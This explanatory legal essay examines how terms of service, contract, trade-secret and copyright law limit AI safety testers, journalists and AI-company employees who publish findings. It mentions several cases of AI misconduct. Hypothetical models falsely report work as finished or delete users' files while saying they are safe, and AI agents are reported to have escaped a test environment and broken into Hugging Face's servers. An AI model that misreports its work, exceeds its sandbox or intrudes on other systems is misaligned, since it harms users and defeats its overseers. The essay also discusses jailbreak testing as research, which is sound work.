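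A tester would also need a judge to hear the argument. OpenAI's consumer terms send most disputes to a private arbitrator unless the customer opts out within 30 days of creating the account. The arbitrator could refuse to enforce the ban, but the decision would not bind anyone in a later case. SpaceXSI sends disputes to courts in two Texas counties. Even if the tester won on public policy, the ruling would only stop the company from enforcing the term against her, and the company could still refuse to sell her further access.

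### When a legislature adds its own penalty

The Constitution matters much more if a state goes beyond ordinary contract remedies and fines anyone who breaks an AI developer's terms by testing the model's safeguards. Such a fine would single out one kind of investigation for punishment, so the state could no longer rely on White's description of a law that simply makes everyone keep their promises. A researcher who was fined could use Judge Lucero's reasoning in the Wyoming case, where the state had to justify the extra penalty it placed on collecting information.

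A cleverer legislature would penalize every breach of every website's terms. That law would treat a safety researcher like a customer who resells concert tickets, and its breadth would help it, as breadth helped Floyd's general noise rule. But it would also let companies decide what the state punishes. If a company's terms forbade conduct that harmed its reputation, the state would fine the company's critics but not its fans, much as Kansas did. A private company may favor its fans when it closes accounts, but a prosecutor enforcing the same clause would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

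*Van Buren* prevents prosecutors from using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as a gag law. Developers can still sue for breach of contract. LinkedIn did so successfully over hiQ's fake accounts, and X Corp. tried the same against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit critic.

### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

Congress has already voided one kind of restrictive term. The online retailer KlearGear had billed a Utah couple $3,500 for a negative review, citing a clause in its terms that forbade customers to harm its reputation. Other businesses used similar clauses. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids any provision in a standard contract that restricts or penalizes a customer's review of the seller's goods, services or conduct. A company breaks the law just by offering a contract that contains one.

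Besides star ratings, the Act protects a "performance assessment" or "other similar analysis", in words or pictures. A researcher who asks a chatbot 500 medical questions, counts the errors and publishes the results has assessed its performance in the ordinary sense. A clause that forbade her to publish without the developer's consent would almost certainly be void.

Most developers, however, forbid testing that would come before a review. OpenAI lets customers publish what they like about ChatGPT but forbids them to run unsolicited safety tests on it. A company would argue that the Act protects reviews but still lets sellers control how customers use the product. A hotel, for example, can forbid guests to light fires to test its alarms, even though it may not punish them for complaining about the alarms.

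The researcher could answer that the Act voids restrictions on her *ability* to make an assessment, and that she cannot assess a safeguard without trying it. Judge McKeown reasoned similarly when she rejected the idea of protecting a book but not the writing of it. The argument is strongest against a ban on benchmarking, since a benchmark has little purpose except assessment, and weaker against a ban on jailbreaking, because a jailbreak also produces the dangerous material the safeguard is meant to withhold. Courts do not appear to have decided either question.

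Anthropic's clause on reputational harm is more open to challenge. If the company used it to suspend a customer who had published accurate test results, she could argue that the clause penalized her for a review, as KlearGear's had. Anthropic might reply that the clause regulates how people use its services and does not mention reviews. That defense would be harder to sustain if the company suspended her the day after she published.

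Several other limits matter to testers:

- The Act protects an individual who is a party to a standard contract. A university that opens an account in its own name is not an individual, and a large customer may have negotiated its terms.
- Companies may still forbid customers to disclose trade secrets and other confidential commercial information. A developer could invoke this exception if a tester extracted a model's hidden instructions.
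- Companies may also forbid the publication of computer viruses and other potentially damaging code or processes. A developer might argue that a working jailbreak belongs in this category.
- The Federal Trade Commission and state officials enforce the Act. A researcher could use it to defend herself against a contract claim, but it does not give her a right to sue.

A California law may help her more. Since 2015 it has barred sellers of consumer goods or services from making customers give up the right to comment on them, and customers can sue for civil penalties. It also forbids a seller to "otherwise penalize" a customer for a protected statement. Closing a critic's account could count as a penalty if she can prove that the company did it because of what she published. Like the federal Act, the California law protects statements and does not mention testing.

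### Why developers want a broad ban

Developers have to act before they know whether a request comes from a tester or an attacker. Suppose two customers, one a tester and the other an attacker, both claim to be chemistry teachers and ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. If the company waits for proof of intent before acting, it may already have given the attacker the recipe.

If a developer published an exception for researchers, attackers would know what to claim. Rivals could also abuse it by collecting answers in bulk, calling that an evaluation, and training their own models on the results. Checking credentials would help, but attackers can steal or invent them, and a strict check would exclude the independent testers who most need the exception. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI lists attempts to circumvent its safeguards alongside violence and weapons development,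 and it may revoke access for any of them.

These are good reasons for automatic filters and quick suspensions, but weaker reasons for a contractual ban, since breaching a contract will not deter someone willing to make a nerve agent. Grok offers some evidence that terms accomplish little without enforcement. xAI had said that it would suspend people who used Grok to make illegal sexualized images, yet *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (January 2026) reports that users generated at least 20,000 of them from December 25, 2025 onward.

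The ban is useful to developers mainly because it lets them close an account for circumventing safeguards without proving what the customer intended. But it harms honest researchers more than attackers. An attacker can open another account under a stolen name, while a researcher who loses her account may also lose access for her other projects. A developer could keep the power to suspend accounts without proof of intent and still promise to restore a researcher's account, and not to sue her, once she had shown what she was doing.

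### Models that anyone can download

When a researcher runs a model with published weights on her own computer, the developer does not see her questions and has no account to close. That freedom helped make Meta's Llama 2 one of the most studied models in 2024, according to Longpre and colleagues.

If a researcher defeats the safeguards of Llama 3.2, Meta could still say that she has broken its policy, end her license and demand that she delete her copy. But it would first have to find out, probably from her published paper, and then go to court. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can end a study in seconds, without having to justify the decision to a judge.

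Other licenses leave the developer with even less control. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and modify them. It also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new flaws in one of them, which it could no longer withdraw. OpenAI restricts similar work on the models that it can monitor and repair. This difference makes some sense for security, because attackers can study a downloaded model in private whatever the license allows, so the developer gains little by discouraging honest testers.

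Local testing also has scientific advantages. A hosted model may change from week to week, but a downloaded copy stays the same, so another researcher can repeat the experiment exactly. The tester can also examine the model's internal calculations, which most hosted services do not expose.

What she learns may not apply to the chatbot that millions of people use. A company can add filters to its hosted model that block certain questions or answers, and these don't come with the weights. If a downloaded model gives instructions for making a poison, the hosted version might still refuse. To find out, she would have to ask it, and the terms of service would apply again. Even if she never used the hosted version, she might have to rent computing power from a cloud company and accept its terms, because the largest open models need more than most researchers own.

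## Damages and court orders against publication

A developer that dislikes a researcher's findings can close her account, sue her for the business it lost after she published, or ask a judge to stop her from publishing. Such a dispute raises three questions: whether anyone broke the law to get the evidence, whether someone may publish it, and who pays for the harm from publication. An American court may decide that an investigator trespassed but still let her publish her footage and not make her pay for the property owner's lost sales.

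### Food Lion's two dollars

In 1992, two ABC journalists lied about their backgrounds to get jobs at Food Lion supermarkets, where they filmed with hidden cameras. The broadcast showed a worker unwrapping expired beef, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Food Lion, Inc. v. Capital Cities/ABC (4th Circuit)*.

Food Lion sued over how the journalists had obtained the footage, claiming fraud, trespass and breach of an employee's duty of loyalty. It did not sue for defamation. To win a defamation case, a prominent company must prove that the story was false and that the journalists knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. Food Lion admitted in court that it did not expect to prove such knowledge or recklessness, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1999), which gives journalists legal help.

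The deception directly cost Food Lion very little. The company originally asked for $2,432.35 for expenses such as the journalists' wages, and in December 1996 the jury awarded $1,402 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *ABC liable for fraud for report on Food Lion practices*, 1997). The jury added more than $5.5 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a wrongdoer rather than compensate the victim. The trial judge found that sum excessive and cut it to $315,000 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Court slashes "excessive" Food Lion punitive damages award*, 1997).

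Food Lion lost most of the remaining damages on appeal. In *Food Lion, Inc. v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc.* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit rejected the fraud claim because Food Lion had received the work it paid for. That also eliminated the punitive damages, which depended on the fraud claim. The court upheld the findings of trespass and disloyalty, for which Food Lion received one dollar each. It held that the journalists had not trespassed by lying on their job applications, but had done so by filming in nonpublic areas for ABC, which went beyond their permission to be there.

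The company also sought compensation for the sales and profits it lost after the broadcast. The trial judge refused, reasoning that customers stayed away because of how the stores handled food, regardless of how ABC had learned of it. The Fourth Circuit also refused, but on First Amendment grounds. Under its ruling, an owner may sue for trespass but cannot collect for damage to its reputation unless it meets the tests of defamation law. Otherwise, a company that could not prove a story false could recover the same losses by suing over the filming. The court called this an "end-run" around the First Amendment. *The Long-Awaited Food Lion Ruling* (Smallman, 1999) reports that the court apparently took the phrase from a brief by an association of investigative reporters.

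The rule fully protects true reports and some false ones, because a prominent company must prove more than an honest mistake. It does not protect journalists from the cost of a long case. ABC won after seven years and millions of dollars in legal fees, and a small newsroom might have settled much sooner. The court also upheld the findings of trespass and disloyalty, and Kirtley (2000) warned journalists in *Don't Pop That Cork* that the ruling was hardly a total victory. North Carolina's legislature later tried to restore large awards through its $5,000-a-day statute.

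Dan Cohen, the campaign worker whom two newspapers named after promising not to, kept his $200,000 in damages even though his loss came from a true report. The Fourth Circuit explained that he had claimed a lost job and lower earnings, not a damaged reputation. This distinction is weak because he lost the job over what the newspapers printed. A better one is that the newspapers had promised to keep his name secret, whereas the ABC journalists had made no promise about what they would broadcast. On this view, an AI tester who breaks a ban on automated questions more closely resembles the journalists, and one who breaks a promise not to publish, the newspapers.

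Owners can recover more than nominal damages if an intrusion forces them to spend money. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld damages against anti-abortion activists who had used false identities to enter Planned Parenthood's conferences and clinics, where they secretly recorded staff. The award covered spending on better security and on protecting people the activists had recorded, costs the court did not regard as damage to reputation.

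### X's lawsuit against its critics

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published reports accusing the social network X of letting hateful and false posts stay up. X sued in July 2023, accusing the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers, according to Kolodny in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*. X alleged that CCDH had broken its terms of service by scraping (collecting data automatically) and had used someone else's login to reach data held by an analytics company. It did not claim defamation. X sought at least tens of millions of dollars, mainly for lost advertising.

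Judge Charles Breyer of the Northern District of California dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X lost advertising sales because advertisers reacted to the reports, not because of the scraping itself, just as ABC's hidden cameras had not caused the problems with Food Lion's meat. The Knight Institute and other civil-liberties groups had urged this approach in a brief arguing that companies should not use contract claims to collect damages for criticism.

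CCDH won in eight months, partly because California lets defendants seek early dismissal of lawsuits aimed at speech on public issues. If they succeed, the plaintiff must usually pay their legal fees. A researcher sued in a state without such a law could face a much longer case, even if she were certain to win.

Breyer's ruling did not give researchers a right to scrape, and X could still have asked for the cost of any extra load on its computers or for an order to stop the collection. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Since November 2024, its terms have also set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaks the terms by accessing more than a million posts in a day. Courts enforce a preset sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss. But because X's sum does not depend on what the researcher publishes, it could be harder to challenge as a penalty on criticism.

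### Publishers who took no part in the wrong

ABC and CCDH had gathered their own evidence. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court considered the case of a publisher who received evidence illegally obtained by someone else.

During a pay dispute at a Pennsylvania school district, an unknown person intercepted a cellphone call between two teachers' union officials. One of them said that if the school board did not offer more, they would have to go to board members' homes and "blow off their front porches". The head of a local taxpayers' group found a tape of the call in his mailbox and gave it to Fred Vopper, a radio host, who played it on the air. The union officials sued under wiretap laws that forbade people to disclose a call if they had reason to know it had been intercepted illegally.

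The Supreme Court ruled for Vopper, six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens stressed that the defendants had played no part in intercepting the call, that they had obtained the tape lawfully and that the call concerned a public issue. The government could punish the person who intercepted the call, but Stevens thought that punishing a law-abiding publisher would do little to deter interceptors, especially when nobody knew who they were.

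Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, took a narrower view than the other four justices in the majority. He emphasized that the call contained a threat of violence, which the speakers had little legitimate interest in keeping private. Without the two justices' votes there would have been no majority, so the protection may be weaker for material that reveals no danger to anyone.

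In 2019 a federal trial judge in New York, John Koeltl, dismissed the Democratic National Committee's lawsuit over emails that Russian agents had stolen and WikiLeaks had published. He held that a publisher may ask a source for stolen documents as well as accept them, provided it does not take part in the theft. Supplying a password or explaining how to get past a security system would be much harder to defend.

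### Australia's ban on publishing covert recordings

Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment. Its High Court has held that the Constitution implies a freedom to communicate about politics and government, and this freedom limits what legislatures can do. Australian judges are also more willing than American ones to forbid publication.

New South Wales makes it a crime to publish, or even possess, a recording that someone made by trespassing with a hidden camera. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, and the law has no general exception for footage that the public has an interest in seeing. Iowa's camera law does not restrict publication.

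Farm Transparency International, an animal advocacy group, challenged the ban. In August 2022 the High Court upheld it, four to three, as it applied to people who had been complicit in the trespass. The court did not decide whether the state could punish a newspaper that had merely received the footage. Justice Stephen Gageler dissented because he thought the ban was too blunt, treating a recording of serious cruelty the same as one that exposed nothing of public importance.

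### Who owns the slaughterhouse footage?

The same group soon faced a civil lawsuit in the neighboring state of Victoria. Between January and April 2024, its members entered a goat slaughterhouse seven times at night by crawling under the fence. They hid cameras in the ceilings, making one hole near a 415-volt cable. The cameras recorded about 14 shifts, and the group edited the footage into a 14-minute video, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *The Game Meats Company of Australia v Farm Transparency International Ltd* (2024).

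The group first complained to the federal agriculture department. Unhappy with the response, it sent footage to the television network Channel Seven, which ran a story without showing the footage. The group then posted footage online. The owner, the Game Meats Company, quickly obtained a temporary order that made the group take it down.

The group said the video showed goats that were still conscious when workers cut their throats, in breach of the national standard. A government veterinarian who worked at the plant testified that it showed neither cruelty nor a breach. The trial judge made no finding on the point. He awarded the company $30,000 for the trespass and $100,000 to punish the group, but refused to stop publication.

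In August 2025 an appeals court gave the company much more by declaring that the group held the copyright in the footage on a **constructive trust** for the company. Copyright in a film normally belongs to whoever makes it, but under a constructive trust a court treats property as belonging in substance to someone else, because it would be unconscionable for the legal owner to keep it. The company could then have sued anyone who copied the footage, including Channel Seven.

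Food Lion had tried something similar in 1995, but its claim failed. It claimed the copyright in ABC's tapes, arguing that the journalists had made the tapes on its property after getting their jobs by fraud, and asked for $100 million, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Grocery chain tries to claim copyright in ABC video footage* (1995).

On November 11, 2026, the High Court of Australia set aside the copyright order in *Farm Transparency International Limited v The Game Meats Company of Australia*. It took the more limited course that two advocacy groups, the Human Rights Law Centre and the Alliance for Journalists' Freedom, had recommended in their *Outline of Oral Submissions* (2026), which argued against creating a constructive trust when other orders could do full justice. But the court also forbade Farm Transparency to publish the footage and ordered it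 to destroy its copies. The Hawkesbury Gazette's *The public's ability to hold power to account* (2026) welcomed the decision because the remedy applied only to the group that had trespassed.

Channel Seven can therefore broadcast the footage if it still has a copy, but the people who filmed it cannot. Hicks and Bromberg (2026), in *Australia*, note that this protection for third parties works only if they receive the footage before a court intervenes. The company acted so fast that the video never circulated widely. Going to the regulator first, as this group did, gives the owner time to get an order, while sending copies to several newsrooms on the first day makes an investigator much harder to stop. The ruling therefore gives activists a reason to publish before officials can investigate.

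### Is a small award enough?

Owners complain that a court that awards two dollars for a deliberate trespass has given them a right without a remedy. The Game Meats Company of Australia's *Respondent's Submissions* (2026) develops this argument at length, relying on the trial judge's findings that the group broke the law as a regular part of its work, felt no remorse and could raise money from supporters to cover an award. Damages will not deter a group from trespassing if it can treat them as an operating expense.

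The lawyers also argued that a trespass can keep causing harm after the trespasser leaves. Someone who digs a pit on a neighbor's land is liable for the pit as well as for entering the land. They compared the footage to treasure that a man with a metal detector digs up at night on his neighbor's land and cannot legally keep.

The deterrence argument is good, but a court can meet it by raising the penalty for the trespass, as the trial judge did with his $100,000, without restricting what anyone says afterward. The comparison with treasure is weaker. A landowner who recovers treasure can sell or display it, but the slaughterhouse wanted control of the footage so that nobody would see it. The video also hurts the business only through what viewers think of it, unlike the pit, which would harm any owner.

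Hicks and Bromberg go further and say that when a business loses customers because of accurate information, that is democracy working, not a harm. They overlook law professor Roger McEowen's point that even an accurate picture of a packing plant can horrify people who do not understand it. But the company can respond with its own explanation without a court order.

### A newspaper receives a leaked safety report

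Suppose an employee of an AI developer sends a newspaper an internal safety report. The report shows that the company released a model after tests found that the model often reported to users that work was finished when it was not. An appendix describes how the company trained the model.

The newspaper has a strong legal defense for publishing the test results. Like Vopper, it took no part in obtaining the document, and the safety of a widely used product is a public issue. If customers leave, the company cannot recover the lost revenue unless it proves defamation. American judges rarely grant a **prior restraint**, an order that stops speech before publication. The employee's legal position is separate, but the law gives insiders some immunity for trade secrets they report in confidence.

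Trade-secret law gives the company its best claim, because disclosure itself is the violation. Under federal law, a person can be liable for disclosing a trade secret if the owner took reasonable steps to protect it and the person had reason to know that their source was breaking a duty of secrecy. The newspaper would know that a source who handed over an internal report marked confidential was breaking such a duty. If the newspaper were liable, the company could seek compensation for losses caused by the disclosure, which it could not otherwise recover under *Food Lion*. For malicious conduct, it could also seek up to twice that amount in additional damages.

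In *Bartnicki*, Justice Stevens expressly left open whether the First Amendment would protect someone who disclosed trade secrets. Lower courts have mostly distinguished between information that matters to the public and purely technical detail. Judge Koeltl protected the publication of Democratic Party documents even though the party said they contained trade secrets. In 1999 a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website from posting Ford's internal documents, even though the site's owner had probably broken the state's trade-secret law. Some of those documents concerned quality problems with a Mustang engine.

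The California Supreme Court was less protective in 2003. It held that a judge could bar a man from posting a program for decrypting DVDs if the program was a trade secret, because its technical content had no bearing on any public debate. The order was later overturned because the program had already spread so widely that it was no longer secret.

The newspaper should therefore be able to report the failed tests and the decision to release the model, but printing the appendix would be a serious risk. The company might argue that even the failures are secrets, since a rival could learn from them which training methods to avoid. That argument has some force for a detailed account of failed experiments, but little for the finding that the model misleads its users, which hurts the company mainly because customers would care.

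An AI developer can also use copyright to hinder publication. The Australian slaughterhouse had to ask a court for the copyright in someone else's film, but a developer ordinarily owns the copyright in its own safety report. Quoting key passages in a news story is likely to be fair use, a defense that allows limited copying for purposes such as reporting. Posting the whole report is riskier. The developer can send a takedown notice to the website's host, which will usually remove the material to avoid liability. The newspaper can object, but the host must normally wait at least ten business days before restoring it.

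A recent ruling makes such notices harder to challenge. *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (Gedlu, 2026) reports that a federal court in Massachusetts allowed a copyright owner to send one if it sincerely believes its copyright was infringed, even if that belief is unreasonable and self-serving. EFF, which represents the local news outlet that lost, plans to appeal. Until a higher court disagrees, a developer might use a notice to keep a leaked report offline during the days when most people would have looked for it.

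### A tester publishes results after breaking the terms

Suppose a researcher uses software to ask a chatbot 10,000 questions about medicine, although the chatbot's terms forbid automated collection. She publishes the error rate, and several hospitals cancel their contracts with the developer. She gathered the evidence herself, so she cannot rely on *Bartnicki* as the newspaper could.

The developer could sue her for breach of contract, but *Food Lion* and the CCDH ruling are strong arguments against making her pay for the lost hospitals. The company would have to look for losses that the breach itself caused, which might include the cost of the computing power her questions used, if she had not already paid for it, or of the time its engineers spent investigating her account. Punitive damages are generally not available for breach of contract. A fraud claim could make them available if she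 had used a false name, though Food Lion lost its fraud claim because the lies had cost it nothing.

The developer might also claim the cost of correcting the chatbot, citing the security costs Planned Parenthood recovered. She could answer that Planned Parenthood was paying to keep intruders out, whereas the developer was repairing a fault that existed before she used the chatbot. The developer would have had to make the same repair if a doctor had reported the fault. It has a better claim for the cost of blocking a technique she used to get around its limits on automated requests.

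A judge might order her to stop testing, which would leave her free to publish what she had already found. An order against publication is unlikely unless she had promised confidentiality, and a ban on automated collection contains no such promise. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped anti-abortion activists from releasing recordings of the National Abortion Federation's meetings, which they had attended after signing confidentiality agreements. In Australia, the High Court's order against Farm Transparency would give the developer a more useful precedent, although that case involved trespass, while she broke a contract and the developer itself sent her the answers.

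Trade-secret law usually does not cover answers that any customer can get, but it may cover them when they are collected in bulk. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit considered a case against a company that had used software to copy millions of insurance quotes from a rival's public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court held that taking so many might be theft of a trade secret because together they revealed much of the rival's database. A developer could make the same argument against someone who used 10,000 answers to build a competing chatbot. The developer would have trouble making that argument against the researcher if she published only the error rate and a few examples, since neither would let a rival reproduce the model.

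## Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements

An outside tester has usually accepted only the terms of service. Employees and invited evaluators see far more, and they sign stricter agreements about what they may tell others. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer learns that a model due for release sometimes deletes users' files and then reports that the files are safe. Four kinds of contract clause could stop her from disclosing this.

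A confidentiality agreement can forbid an AI developer's employee to reveal test results. She may still call the company careless, but she can't use the results to show why she thinks so. A court will generally enforce the agreement if she received something in return, such as the job, and the information is secret. Trade-secret law protects much of the same material even without a contract.

A non-disparagement agreement would stop a former employee from calling the company careless, even after a newspaper had printed the test results, but would still let her praise it. A legislature that imposed such a rule would be discriminating by viewpoint, as Kansas did in its agricultural gag law, but under *Cohen* a court can usually enforce a private promise of silence. The company must give something in exchange, typically severance pay. Outsiders may not notice the effect, because they see only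 that former employees don't criticize the company.

A duty to report only inside the company lets an employee tell a manager or the board, but nobody else. The company can enforce it by firing her, without going to court. Internal reports can get a fault fixed quickly, but they leave the company to decide whether customers ever hear of it. They can also be risky for the employee. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that the company admonished him for sending the board a memo about its poor security, and later told him that it would not have fired him without the memo. OpenAI's stated reason was leaking. It gave the same reason for firing a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

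Finally, the company may have a right to approve what she publishes. This right can cover material that isn't secret, and the company can block publication simply by not answering. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes a dispute over such control. After the researcher, Cunningham, left OpenAI, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company was "not just a research institution" and had to take responsibility for outcomes. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Readers cannot judge such a dispute without seeing the papers the company allegedly held back.

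### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the stake in the company that employees had already earned. Companies normally pay departing employees extra for their silence, rather than threatening to take away something they thought they owned.

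Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. By refusing, he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Because he had not signed, he was free to say what he had given up, and his public remarks helped expose the practice.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. It also released former employees from their promises not to criticize it, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

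In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence concerns about risk, and to create an anonymous channel for raising those concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and that employees should use such a channel first if it existed. But if it failed, they asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks.

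That last request is the hardest for a company to grant, because the employee would decide when the channel had failed. But a company that granted only the letter's other requests could still keep evidence of a serious fault internal.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

A later dispute at OpenAI concerned communication with outside investigators the company had invited in. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, to investigate, and METR published a report in late August.

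On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the violations.

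Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that its messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly.

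The sides still disagreed on this point two weeks later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reported that the company claimed a "significant breach of trust," while the researchers said that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs.

Both accounts could be partly true. A manager can assign an employee to answer an evaluator's questions and still forbid her to hand over certain documents. An outsider would need to see Korbak's messages and the instructions he received to tell whether he broke such a restriction, and OpenAI's confidentiality rules probably cover both. Even if OpenAI was right about the violations, the dismissals may still affect evaluations, because employees who don't know exactly what their former colleagues did wrong have a reason to tell METR less.

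### Federal rules against such agreements

The strongest American rule comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets. Its Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to "impede" a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement over such a report breaks the rule.

The SEC has fined companies under the rule merely for writing such a clause. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for requiring witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement that the company might discipline them if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no employee who had stayed silent as a result. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for separation agreements that allowed former employees to contact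 regulators but made them give up any financial reward for doing so.

In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had violated the rule by requiring employees to waive whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The Monolith case shows that the rule also applies to privately held companies.

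But the rule covers only possible securities violations. It would cover an engineer's discovery that a model deletes files only if the company had also misled investors about the problem.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate any suspected violation of law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists. It also may not cover reports about a dangerous model, because building one may not violate any law.

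Even a disclosure to a lawyer can lead to a lawsuit. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a trade-secret claim by the insurer Unum against an employee who had given company documents to his lawyer. The judge could not yet tell whether the employee had taken them only to report wrongdoing. The text of the immunity also mentions only trade-secret law, so a company may still be able to sue for breach of contract.

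Labor law protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that a Michigan hospital had broken the law simply by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses. An appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 without endorsing the Board's broader reasoning. Labor law's protection for acting together generally doesn't cover managers and supervisors.

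Labor law is less likely to protect complaints about a product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programs. They were in a pay dispute, but the leaflets didn't mention it. Engineers who complained that a rushed release was forcing them to work unsafe hours would have a better claim than those who warned only that the model was dangerous to customers.

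None of these federal rules clearly protects an employee who gives confidential test results to METR. METR is neither a government agency nor her lawyer, and the results may have no connection to her working conditions. Lawmakers have proposed and enacted AI whistleblower laws that may protect some of these disclosures.

### Voiding a clause or punishing it

A legislature can make a clause unenforceable or punish a company for writing it. The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 does only the first. In sexual harassment disputes, a court may not enforce a secrecy or non-disparagement clause signed before the dispute arose, but the Act has no penalty for putting one in a contract.

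| Rule | What people may disclose or discuss | Consequence of merely writing the clause |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Possible securities violations, to SEC staff | The SEC can fine the company |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Trade secrets, in confidence, to officials or lawyers | Without a notice of the immunity, the employer loses extra damages and legal fees against that employee |
| National Labor Relations Act | Pay and working conditions | The Board can order the employer to withdraw an unlawful clause |
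| Speak Out Act | Sexual harassment and assault | None |
| Consumer Review Fairness Act | Customers' reviews | Federal and state officials can sue |

The Speak Out Act helps an employee only after she has spoken and the company has threatened to sue, so she has to take the first risk. If she believes the clause and stays silent, no case arises and the company loses nothing by having written it. This weakness matters in practice because people often obey clauses that no court would enforce.

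OpenAI's exit agreements could also work without being enforced. Altman said the company never took anyone's equity, but the threat of losing it gave departing employees a strong reason to sign. A rule that only voided the provision would have helped employees willing to risk valuable equity in court. Fining companies for including the provision could have protected those who were afraid to object. However, fines force companies' lawyers to predict which clauses a regulator will object to, and some will cut legitimate secrecy terms to be safe.

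### Who approves an evaluator's report

Evaluators need permission to enter, so developers can ask for control over publication before the work begins. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed evaluators' "editorial independence". Yet both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), which relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to rivals. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators and barring any evaluator from working at two developers at once.

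*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept a right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it removed secret details but did not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose large cuts.

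For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used them. No company could veto the public report, but each could redact its own information, or withdraw without METR announcing it, before approving any information for release. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also said that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor central, and that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgment.

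That admission is more informative than the usual statement that a review was independent. According to its description of its funding, METR takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models. It still needs the companies to invite it back, so refusing their money does not remove the pressure.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the August report on the Hugging Face break-in, which METR wrote with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand logs of the agents' activity. After OpenAI commented on a draft, the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone. They said they had omitted nothing relevant to their conclusions except the cuts they identified.

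A company with a formal veto over a report doesn't always censor it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review or redacted any part of it, but the company removed nothing. However, they based their review solely on the company's internal version of the report, so they had relatively few secrets to reveal.

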